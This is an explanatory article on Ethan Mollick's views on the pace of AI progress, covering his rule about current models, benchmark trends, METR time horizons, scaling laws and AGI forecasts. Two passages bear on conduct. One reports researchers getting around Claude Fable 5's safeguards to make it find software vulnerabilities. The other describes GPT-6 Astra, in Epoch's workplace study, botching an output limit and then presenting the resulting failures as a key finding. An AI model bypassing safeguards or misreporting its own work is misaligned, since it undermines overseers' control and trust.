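# Ethan Mollick on the pace of AI progress and planning for better models

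## The rule "assume this is the worst AI you will ever use"

Ethan Mollick is a professor of management at the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, where he studies how artificial intelligence affects work and education. He writes the newsletter One Useful Thing and has published two books on AI for general readers, *Co-Intelligence* (2024) and *Co-Existence* (2026). Since 2023 he has argued that AI is improving fast, that people should treat current models as the worst they will ever use, and that organizations are wrong to plan for the AI they have instead of the AI that is coming. Managers and teachers read him mostly for practical help. He told Stanford Seed (2024), a Stanford institute that works with entrepreneurs in emerging markets, that AI companies have no secret instruction manual for their own products and have never considered how a small business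 owner in Sierra Leone might use them. So he tests the products himself and publishes his prompts and results. He also co-founded a start-up and taught entrepreneurship for more than a decade, and he had made AI compulsory in all his Wharton classes by the time *Co-Intelligence* appeared.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. In June 2026, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, were the three makers of frontier models, and that Chinese developers were typically six to twelve months behind. The Chinese models he meant have open weights, so anyone may download, run and modify them. An agent is an AI system that takes a goal and carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, whereas a chatbot answers one message at a time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI)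 is, loosely, an AI that outperforms humans at every task. Definitions vary, and OpenAI's official one, quoted in Fortune (2025), is narrower: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

Mollick and his co-authors use the phrase "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary around what AI does well. He explains it with a map on which the harder a person finds a task, the farther it sits from the center, and a wall encloses the tasks that AI does well. The wall is uneven because AI can do some tasks that people find very hard, such as winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad or writing a legal brief as good as an expensive attorney's, but struggles with easier ones, such as counting the objects in a picture or knowing when to say "I don't know." In a controlled trial that Mollick and colleagues ran at Boston Consulting Group, consultants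 with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced 40% better results than consultants without it. But nobody could have known in advance which tasks would benefit, Mollick wrote in *Signs and Portents* (One Useful Thing, January 2024), so people have to use the AI to find out.

### The fourth rule and its logic

*Co-Intelligence* contains four rules for working with AI. The first three are to always invite AI to the table, to be the human in the loop, and to treat AI like a person (but tell it what kind of person it is). The fourth is to assume this is the worst AI you will ever use.

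The fourth rule corrects the first. People who invite AI to the table will see it fail at many tasks, but Mollick argues that each failure shows only what one model could do at the time. According to Big Think's account of the rule, whatever has worked will probably work better, and "any failure you've had is worth reevaluating." People learn the opposite habit from ordinary software, because a program that couldn't do something last year usually still can't. In July 2024, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Mollick suggested keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do and retrying them whenever a new model comes out. Mollick's example was writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery, which no AI could do then.

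People who repeat the slogan may mean that the best available AI does not get worse, that it gets better quickly, or that it will go on getting better. Only the first claim follows from the words, and it is almost trivially true. A trained model is a file, so if next month's model disappoints, people can keep using this month's. The quality of the best model released so far can therefore stay flat but cannot fall. The claim would hold even if every AI company closed tomorrow and AI never improved again.

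This makes the literal rule safe but not very informative. A manager deciding whether to retrain a department wants to know how fast the maximum is rising and whether it will keep rising, and answering either question requires evidence beyond the slogan. Even the safe claim depends on the model file remaining available, an assumption that is easy to overlook.

### Four futures

Mollick did not leave speed and duration to the slogan. The last chapter of *Co-Intelligence* lays out four futures, and they differ in exactly those two respects:

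- As Good as It Gets: AI stops improving, because the technology reaches a limit or because regulators or courts halt it. Mollick still expected large effects on highly paid creative and analytical work, with AI complementing people more than replacing them.
- Slow Growth: Improvement continues at a reduced rate, as training costs climb, good text to train on runs short, or the current kind of model nears its technical limits. AI takes on more complex work each year. Tasks change more than jobs do, and more jobs appear than vanish.
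- Exponential Growth: The fast pace holds, perhaps because AI systems help to build their successors. AI-driven hacking and influence campaigns outrun governments. Models a hundred times better than GPT-4 start to take over human work, and shorter working weeks or a basic income might become real policies.
- The Machine God: Machines reach AGI and human supremacy ends. Nobody knows what happens after that.

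The bare rule is true in all four, including the first.

Mollick's *Co-Intelligence* puts slow growth at 10% to 20% a year. That is faster than the name suggests, since a quantity doubles in about seven years at the lower rate and just under four at the higher. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own journal, described the middle two futures as linear and exponential growth, but both are exponential if the percentage rate is constant. They differ in doubling time, which Mollick at one point put at five to nine months for the growth then under way.

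He thought the middle two futures were most likely, and he argued against the first in more detail than against the last. In *Signs and Portents* he called it "very unlikely" that AI would never exceed GPT-4, because stronger models were already in development. He also didn't expect the courts to stop them. The New York Times had just sued OpenAI for training on its articles, and Mollick answered that some companies already trained only on data they had clear rights to, that countries such as Japan appeared to view copyright differently, and that no one could recall the open models already in circulation. If progress did stop, he thought law or regulation was a more likely cause than a technical limit. He also thought most people were planning for this first future, which he considered the least likely.

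Mollick had a weaker case against the Machine God scenario. He thought the chance of sentient machines was small and included the scenario because "enough serious people" worried about it. He also wrote, in a passage that the blog post *Living and working with AI* quotes, that dwelling on superintelligent machines distracts people from "the more likely second and third scenarios," in which AI is everywhere but humans still control it and have choices to make. That may be a good reason for a business reader to spend time on the middle scenarios, but it isn't evidence about whether AGI will arrive. His January 2024 forecast combined the two middle scenarios, with development speeding up for a while and then slowing under technical, economic or legal limits.

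### The rule against the record

On October 20, 2026, the day *Co-Existence* came out, Mollick looked back at the rule in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) and called it "literally true at every moment since." By his account, GPT-4 was undeniably the best model in the world from early 2023 to early 2024. Since then twenty models have held the lead, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, an average of one new leader every six or seven weeks. There are now 180 models better than GPT-4 was at its release, and nineteen of them can run on a modern smartphone.

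Mollick delegated the research and charts for that post to agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. The figure of 180 must depend on which scores are used to rank the models, but another ranking would hardly change it enough to matter. The nineteen phone models are the most relevant to the rule, because a model stored on someone's own device keeps working when a company retires a service or a government blocks one. For anyone who has such a model, the standard of GPT-4 in 2023 is now the minimum.

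Mollick's own writing gives the first reason to doubt that the rule is "literally true at every moment." When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered a family of models of very different strength and a router, software that chose which model would answer each request and how much effort to spend. Mollick gave it one of his standing tests, asking for code that draws an otter using a laptop on a plane. This is hard because the model has to compose the picture from simple shapes without seeing it. He reported in One Useful Thing that about two thirds of the time the router treated this as an easy problem and he got an instant answer, presumably from the weakest model. The rest of the time the request went to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and he got a much better otter six or seven seconds later. Adding "think hard" to the prompt made it more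 likely that the reasoning model would answer. Paying subscribers could also pick the stronger model themselves.

Two days after the launch, Mollick put the complaint more sharply, saying that people who asked GPT-5 a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes "one of the worst AIs available," even within one conversation. He pointed to rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which placed GPT-5 first at its highest setting but below GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, at its minimal setting. Someone who moved from GPT-4.1 to the new default could therefore have got worse AI on some questions than the week before. But most people had never used models near the frontier, so even a faulty router gave many of them better AI than they had been using. Later that month, Mollick reported OpenAI's figures in One Useful Thing. Within days of the launch, the share of paying customers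 who had used a reasoning model rose from 7% to 24%, and the share of free customers using the most powerful models rose from almost zero to 7%.

The events of June 2026 fit the rule less well, because this time the best models became unavailable. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the dates. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a select group. *Anthropic's AI models are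 back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

For nineteen days, Fable users had to use a weaker model than the one they had on June 11. Mollick mentioned in his June 30 newsletter that government intervention had temporarily stopped access to Fable and GPT-5.6. The interruption was also a brief, mild case of what he had thought most likely to bring about the As Good as It Gets scenario, a legal halt rather than a technical one.

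Fable came back with new restrictions. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a stricter safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and each blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic notifies the user when this happens, which makes the arrangement more honest than the GPT-5 router, but some programmers were still getting a lesser model for work that Fable could have done. Most plans also included Fable in their usage limits only until July 7, after which subscribers had to use credits.

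A third difficulty, which arises even when no one loses access to a model, is that some abilities have hardly improved. In the same October post in which he declares the rule literally true, Mollick writes that AI "is still quite a bad long-form writer," while mathematics went from terrible to superhuman over the same thirty months. Suppose a publisher tried AI on a novel in early 2024, disliked the result and decided to wait for a better model. Some twenty better models have come out since, and by Mollick's judgment the publisher would still be waiting. This doesn't contradict the claim that the best AI never gets worse, but it weakens the lesson people draw from it, that a failure today is likely to be a success soon. On a jagged frontier, a model can improve enormously on average and barely at all on the task someone cares about, so a past failure is a reason to test again but only a weak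 reason to expect success.

The rule holds for the best model anyone has built, judged on its overall abilities rather than skill by skill. It also roughly holds for the best model an ordinary customer can get, because the June withdrawal lasted under three weeks and GPT-5 subscribers could bypass the router by choosing a model from a menu. It does not cover whichever model happens to answer a given question on a given day. Anyone applying the rule after a bad result should therefore find out which model produced it before drawing conclusions about AI, then try the task again when a stronger model appears.

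## How fast AI is improving, by Mollick's measures

Mollick calls the pace of AI progress "exponential." That is a stronger claim than saying AI is getting better fast, because it implies a constant doubling time, and testing it requires a measurable quantity. In *The Shape of the Thing*, a March 2026 newsletter post, Mollick offered pictures of otters, a chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, and charts of four other tests.

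### Otters and exams

For several years Mollick has given image generators the prompt "otter on a plane using wifi" and compared the results. The drawing he wanted from GPT-5 was a harder version of this test. By April 2025 the images were nearly perfect, so he moved on to video. In March 2026 he asked a ByteDance video model for a documentary about how otters view the otter test, and found the first result "pretty perfect" apart from one mispronunciation. In October he announced that the otter test "has fallen."

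The otter pictures are good evidence that image generators improved enormously, but they don't show whether the improvement was exponential. The pictures have no score, and steady progress would probably have produced a similar gallery.

The four charts show benchmark scores. The Google-Proof Q&A benchmark (GPQA) consists of questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Mollick says graduate students using Google get 34% right outside their own field and about 70% inside it, while the best AIs got 94%. For GDPval, industry experts compare an AI's work on a complex task with an experienced professional's. The latest models matched or beat the professional 82% of the time. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from academics. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out in early 2025, and that Google's Gemini 3.1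 later scored 44.7%. The last chart covers Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of 20 types of puzzle.

Mollick concluded that all four showed rapid gains with few signs of slowing, "at least until they reach the top possible score on the test."

### METR's time horizon

The other chart has no top score. METR, an organization that evaluates what AI models can do by themselves, estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled professional. It pays people to do most of the tasks and times them, and for the rest it uses expert estimates or times from quality-assurance tests. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks, six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent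 runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR gets the figure by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. The predicted chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon to anyone who needs dependable work. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours if β = 1, and one hour if the curve is flatter, with β = 0.5.

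Even the 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In October 2026 Mollick wrote that the amount of work AI could do had doubled eight times between GPT-4's release and the end of METR's measure, from four minutes to 17 hours. His arithmetic is right, since four minutes doubled eight times is 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the 17-hour figure dates from April 2026, so the eight doublings took 37 months, or about 4.6 months each. Mollick dates the four-minute task to 2024. GPT-4 was still the best model at the start of that year, but counting from January 2024 would shorten the doubling time to 3.4 months and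 make progress look faster than it was.

The 17-hour figure is the less reliable of the two. METR's tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so very capable models solve nearly all of them and METR can't tell how much further the models' ability extends. METR enlarged the task suite in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on it. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger suite "nearly saturated." When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the last point on Mollick's curve is just above that limit.

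*I underestimated AI capabilities again* shows how uncertain METR's time horizon estimates had become. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. But the doubling time is much less uncertain than the horizon. Measured from a four-minute horizon in March 2023, the low end of the interval implies a doubling every 5.5 months and the high end every 3.5 months.

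Growth also sped up during the period that average covers. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from roughly threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). Mollick's figure of 4.6 months falls between the two because his period includes both rates.

The larger problem is that "17 hours of human work" applies only to a particular kind of work. METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an automatic grader can score them. The human times are those of a competent newcomer who doesn't know the project, so an experienced employee would usually be faster. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different absolute levels, so the evidence for rapid doubling is still strong.

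### From 17 hours to 17 weeks

METR's tasks had run out, so Mollick needed another source to track later progress. On June 30 One Useful Thing reported a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone for 14 hours, had built software that would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks to build. In October Mollick wrote that other studies suggest the amount of work AI can do "might be 17 weeks of work, or more." He didn't name the studies, but 17 weeks is the top of Epoch's range.

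The result comes from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR. The AI has to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their original code or using the internet. Each new program must give exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the AI never sees. The 2 to 17 weeks is Epoch's estimate of how long an engineer without AI would need to rebuild one of these programs, a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree with about 16,000 lines of code. Nobody timed a person doing it. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and Opus 4.7's run cost $251.

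Epoch notes that models may have seen the original programs in training. But they rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed to rebuild others that did, so memorization probably isn't the main reason for their success. In June, Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes Epoch and METR's estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. No model solved the hardest programs, which might take a person months.

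Epoch's report therefore supports what Mollick wrote in June, but not the October version, in which he treats the upper end of an estimate for one program as a general level of ability. At 40 hours a week, 17 weeks is 680 hours, forty times METR's figure for the same month. If that figure doubled every 4.6 months, it would take two years to reach 17 weeks and about ten months to reach two weeks. One success on a long task also doesn't establish a 50% success rate across tasks of that length. Rebuilding a program suits AI unusually well because the finished original defines exactly what counts as correct.

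### Exponential or logistic?

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply to *The Shape of the Thing* from the same month, attacks the four charts directly. All four scores are percentages, so none can exceed 100%, while an exponential curve rises through any ceiling. Mollick had drawn such curves through the scores, and the reply works out where they lead:

| Test | When the fitted curve reaches 100% | How the scores compare with the curve |
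|---|---|---|
| GPQA | End of 2025 | The latest eight models all score below it |
| GDPval | About April 21, 2026 | A close fit, but to only five models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2027 | The earliest and latest models are below it, the middle ones above |
| Pencil Puzzle Bench | April 2026 | Four models stay under 10% for years, then scores jump within a month |

The GDPval curve doubles every 237 days and stood at 87% on March 5. By summer, it would have AI beating human experts an impossible 110% of the time, according to the reply. A straight line would fit GPQA better than the exponential does, and a logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling, would fit better still. GDPval also seemed to be slowing already, since the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was 12 percentage points, smaller than any step before it. Mollick himself had once put an asterisk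 on the phrase "Exponential improvements* everywhere" in a post on X and explained that technically he meant logistic improvement. The reply objects that the newsletter never mentions this distinction.

The reply is clearly right about the curves, because no model could beat experts more than 100% of the time, on April 21 or any other date. Mollick nevertheless went further in June, when he listed GDPval in One Useful Thing among measures "increasing at a better than exponential rate," which a percentage can do only briefly.

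The reply goes too far in treating the S shape as evidence that AI itself is slowing down. Suppose a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty:

score = 100 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability rises in equal steps from 2 below the difficulty to 2 above it, the scores are 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88%. The gains are 15, 23, 23 and 15 points, and the next equal step adds only 7. The scores follow an S-curve even though ability rises steadily. If ability speeds up or slows down somewhat, the scores still follow an S-curve, but a lopsided one. By this formula, GPT-5.4's 12-point gain on GDPval, from 71% to 83%, requires as much added ability as a rise from 50% to 67%. The S shape alone therefore can't show whether ability is rising steadily, and neither can Mollick's exponential fits.

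He is also less committed to endless growth than the reply suggests. In *The Shape of the Thing*, he mentions the top possible score and allows that language models may eventually stop improving. In Sana's 2026 podcast interview *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation in the AI era*, he said that AI had gone in a year from tasks of 20 or 30 minutes to tasks of four or six hours. He said there was "no particular reason to expect that this would keep going," although the AI companies saw no barrier. A logistic curve looks exponential early on, so no one can tell the two apart until growth slows. METR says this is why it doesn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons. It has seen no slowing, and without any, tiny differences in the data would imply wildly different ceilings.

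### More ability or more spending?

The reply has a separate objection to METR's chart. Once a model is good enough that running it longer improves its answers, longer horizons may partly reflect more computing rather than a better model. METR measures horizons in human time, not the model's running time, but a bigger computing budget can let a model finish harder tasks. Budgets have grown on the puzzle test, which GPT-5.4 led at $8.08 per attempt, while o3, a 2025 OpenAI model with a far lower score, cost 40 cents. They have also grown on Epoch AI's software test, where one of the largest runs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

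The best evidence that models have also become more efficient is the falling cost of a correct answer, which extra spending can't explain. According to Mollick, one correct answer on GPQA used to cost 30 cents in AI usage and now costs 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. If the fall took the whole thirty months his post covers, the cost halved about every three months. A cheap model can have a low cost per correct answer while getting fewer answers right, so the figure doesn't mean that today's cheapest model equals yesterday's best. The price of a given level of performance has dropped steeply while the price of the best performance has risen, and a buyer may notice only one of these changes, depending on the task.

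### An index without a ceiling

Models eventually score near the maximum on any single test, so Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale of general capability. The scale has no maximum, but it still depends on tests that the best models haven't mastered. In data from September 1, 2026, Epoch found that the best score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without a reasoning step. GPT-5 scored about 12 points above GPT-4.5, so the best score is rising by slightly more than that gap each year.

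A straight line on the index is compatible with exponential progress, because steady gains in points can go with repeated doublings in task length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before comparing them with the index, because a quantity that keeps doubling becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. 14 points therefore does not mean 14% more of anything, and the index does not show how much more useful work a model will do. It can show which models are ahead overall and whether the pace has changed.

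An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found a 90% acceleration in the index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024. Mollick's "better than exponential" fairly describes METR's data across that change, but it fits the following two years less well, because the index then rose at a constant rate.

A possible exception came in November 2026, when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The September trend predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the interval. Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point," and Epoch's scores for existing models also change as it adds results and revises its methods.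 In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 166, three points below its later score. Revisions of that size could account for half of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend.

A single number also hides the jagged frontier, the unevenness of a model's abilities across tasks. When Astra had the top score overall, Lee put it at 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. A programmer who chose between them by overall score would have picked Astra, the weaker of the two at programming.

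### Epoch's own work as a test

Epoch also used its own workplace to test how far these gains carry over to ordinary work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models got 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-center research and research design. Each model had roughly the context a new employee would have, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help.

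Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it. The missing 35% can also be the hardest part. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

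The study somewhat understates what AI can already do, because Epoch took out a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks that AI has mastered makes it more likely that the results will show none mastered. Epoch now partly automates the chart-making task.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models again, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. None met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2, which had just set the index's record.

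## Why Mollick expects progress to continue, and what he says about AGI

A trend can last for years and then stop, so Mollick gives reasons to expect further AI progress as well as charts of past progress. He argues that AI companies can keep improving their models by adding computing power, that they share a goal and so keep going when one method fails, and that AI has begun to help build its successors. He is more guarded about whether this leads to AGI, and he gives no date for it.

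### Two scaling laws

A scaling law is an observed pattern in which models improve predictably as developers multiply computing power and data. Mollick explained the law for training in *Scaling*, a September 2024 post on One Useful Thing. A larger model has more parameters, the adjustable values that determine its predictions of the next word. It needs more training data and more computation, which developers count in FLOPs (single operations such as an addition or a multiplication). A much more capable model needs roughly ten times as much data and computing power as its predecessor, and costs roughly ten times as much.

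Mollick uses BloombergGPT to show the advantage of larger models. The financial-data company Bloomberg trained it on its own high-quality data with 2 × 10²³ FLOPs. GPT-4 had no special training in finance, but it used an estimated hundred times as much compute and generally did better. Mollick also quoted an experiment in which translators worked with models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in model compute made the translators 12.3% quicker and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%. Those gains are useful but require much more compute. If they held, a thousandfold increase would cut a translator's time by about a third.

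The post sorted models into generations. The labels are Mollick's own, and he called them "very rough":

| Label | Dates given in September 2024 | Examples | Training compute (FLOPs) | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen1 | 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Under 10²⁵ | $10 million or less |
| Gen2 | 2023–2024 | GPT-4 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | $100 million or more |
| Gen3 | "2025?-2026?" | GPT-5 and Grok 3, both then unreleased | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | $1 billion or more |
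| Gen4 | In "a couple of years" | None | No figure | Perhaps over $10 billion |

Few of the insiders Mollick had spoken to expected scaling to stop paying off before Gen4.

The second law concerns inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. A week before Mollick's post, OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model that writes out hidden reasoning steps before it replies. It was probably no larger than other Gen2 models, but it did far better in some narrow areas, and its answers improved the longer it worked. Each improvement also takes longer than the last. If every tenfold increase in working time adds the same number of points to a score, an answer that took one minute would take almost 17 hours after three such increases.

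Mollick concluded that even if larger models stopped getting better, companies could still make progress by giving models more time to think. He thought the two laws together "virtually" guaranteed that the race would continue. This is a good answer to the worry that bigger training runs will stop working, but a weaker one to a shortage of chips, electricity or money, because training and inference both need all three.

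Two years later, in September 2026, he had an example of the second law. Thousands of OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Mollick (2026) writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that they exchanged about 2.7 million messages, with very little direction from people. He took this as a case of the "Bitter Lesson," an old finding in AI research that more computing and better learning systems tend to beat elaborate rules designed by people.

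David Karpf, a self-described skeptic, replied in *The Infinite Money Trick* (2026) with a saying from project management: a project can be fast, good or cheap, but only two of the three. He accepts that the new agents can do things the previous ones couldn't. His saying fits both scaling laws, under which each further gain costs a multiple of the last. Falling prices offset part of that increase, but the laws don't determine who will keep paying.

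### The lesson of Moore's Law

Mollick's first academic paper was about Moore's Law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years since the 1960s. He found that it described a process rather than a technology. Gordon Moore had based his original predictions partly on inside knowledge of a technology called CCD, which he thought would revolutionize chips. CCD failed to do so, but the doubling continued because chip companies had adopted that rate as their target. Many teams were therefore working on different ways to reach the next generation, and outsiders saw the trend line but not the failures.

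In mid-2024, Mollick argued in One Useful Thing that AGI gives the AI industry a common goal and that investors are paying for many attempts to reach it. Even if the companies are wrong about AGI, he wrote, they will probably make their systems much more capable while pursuing it, and users won't care which design succeeds.

Reasoning models are good evidence for this argument, because they gave the industry a second way to improve its products while most attention was still on training larger models. But the comparison with chips is loose. Chip makers had a numerical target and could tell whether they were on schedule, whereas Mollick himself calls AGI "vaguely defined" and says nobody can measure how far the labs have progressed toward it. A shared goal also doesn't guarantee that a solution is within reach. Physicists have pursued fusion power by several routes for decades, and in a year-end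 2025 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Mollick still listed fusion among future technologies. The argument shows why the failure of one method need not end progress, but not that another method will be ready in time.

### AI that helps to build AI

By March 2026 Mollick had another reason to expect progress to continue, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then help build the next. In *The Shape of the Thing*, he cited statements from three companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described using models that are good at coding and AI research to produce the next generation, and said Anthropic's engineers barely wrote code themselves anymore. OpenAI had called its February coding model "instrumental in creating itself." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had acknowledged that all the major labs were trying to close the loop,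 but warned that some capabilities were missing.

All three have products to sell, and a model can be "instrumental" in its own creation without making research much faster. Mollick acknowledged that the labs might run short of computing power or data, or that AI research might be too hard. If models did start to speed up the development of their successors, AI would improve faster.

He also said in his 2026 podcast interview with Sana that a takeoff may be less dramatic than people think as long as AI stays jagged. A standard formula for speeding up part of a process shows why. If AI does a share f of the research s times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, research as a whole goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. If AI did 80% of the work instantly, research would go only five times faster, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before. A twentyfold gain would require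 AI to take over at least 95% of the work. Progress on AI's weakest skills may therefore matter more to a takeoff than further progress on its strongest.

### What he expected, and when

In January 2024, no competitor had yet beaten GPT-4, though several kept saying they would. In *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, a One Useful Thing essay on whether to postpone projects until AI improves, Mollick called this an awkward time for predictions. He still predicted that AI would become "significantly better than GPT-4 (with a chance of AGI on the side)" and would keep improving at the previous year's pace, "at least for now."

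Eight months later, the leading models were all still Gen2. Mollick called this "a brief intergenerational pause" and expected development to accelerate. He also thought independent agents, which technology companies had long promised, were "likely just around the corner."

Talk about AI in 2025 swung between superintelligence and a slowdown. Mollick's January post "Prophecies of the Flood" discussed industry insiders' predictions of a flood of machine intelligence. *Put On Your Waders* (2025), a response by a teacher who had assigned his book, argues that Mollick was still too enthusiastic about adopting AI broadly, but more nuanced than that suggests. When GPT-5 arrived in August with a faulty router, Mollick titled his post about it "GPT-5: It Just Does Stuff" and subtitled it "Putting the AI in Charge." In November he judged Google's Gemini 3 by what it could do unsupervised. He describes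 arguing about statistical methods with an agent that had built its own research environment, but adds that it "still needs a manager who can guide and check it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He told Knowledge at Wharton that "we haven't hit the wall yet," and by the end of the year he considered the absence of a slowdown the biggest AI news of 2025.

In March 2026 Mollick conceded that improvement might hit a wall and organizations might absorb the changes gradually, then added, "But I wouldn't bet on it." He told Sana that the continued acceleration was "a little surprising," because he had expected AI to keep improving but with some slowing of the exponential. On June 9 he reviewed Claude Fable 5 in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* and called the model "a very real leap" over every other model he had used.

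That month he also wrote on Bluesky that "a ton of money" was riding on the hope that the leading labs' exponential progress would end soon (the news aggregator PulseAugur carries part of the post). An end to it would make small and open models viable, lower costs and give businesses time to react. Mollick thought this might happen, or even must, but it hadn't yet. His view was the same in September, when *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) opened by placing AI "still on an exponential curve."

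### Other people's dates for AGI

When Mollick discusses when AGI might arrive, he reports other people's estimates. In January 2024 he cited a prediction market forecast of "weak" AGI in a little over two years and full AGI within a decade. Weak AGI meant performing at the 75th percentile of human ability across subjects. In mid-2024 he cited a 2023 survey in which computer scientists gave an average date of 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027, prediction markets pointing to 2033, and company insiders who spoke of 2027 or "five years." He told readers to come away with "high levels of uncertainty."

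The forecast date for weak AGI has arrived, and whether the forecast was right depends on the test. The best models' results against professionals on GDPval suggest it was, but when Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, none met the employee standard.

Predictions of when full AGI will arrive have since moved in both directions. The podcast host Robert Wiblin recorded an explanation of why many experts had pushed their dates back, but opinion shifted again before he published it. He thinks the newer evidence of acceleration is less decisive than it first looks. After the release of Fable 5, AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* said that people are still "profoundly uncertain," and that "any year now" has been a reasonable answer for quite a few years in a row.

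A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 25%, well above the survey's 10%. Some of the difference may come from the definitions. The post defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, while the description Mollick gave alongside the survey requires it to outperform humans at every task.

Mollick recommended an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as a very good overview of the case for much longer timelines. In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), they argued that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, not which new abilities will appear, and that developers would run short of good training data. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) focuses more on adoption. They argue that even if AI methods advance quickly, people need decades to turn them into dependable products and reorganize work around them.

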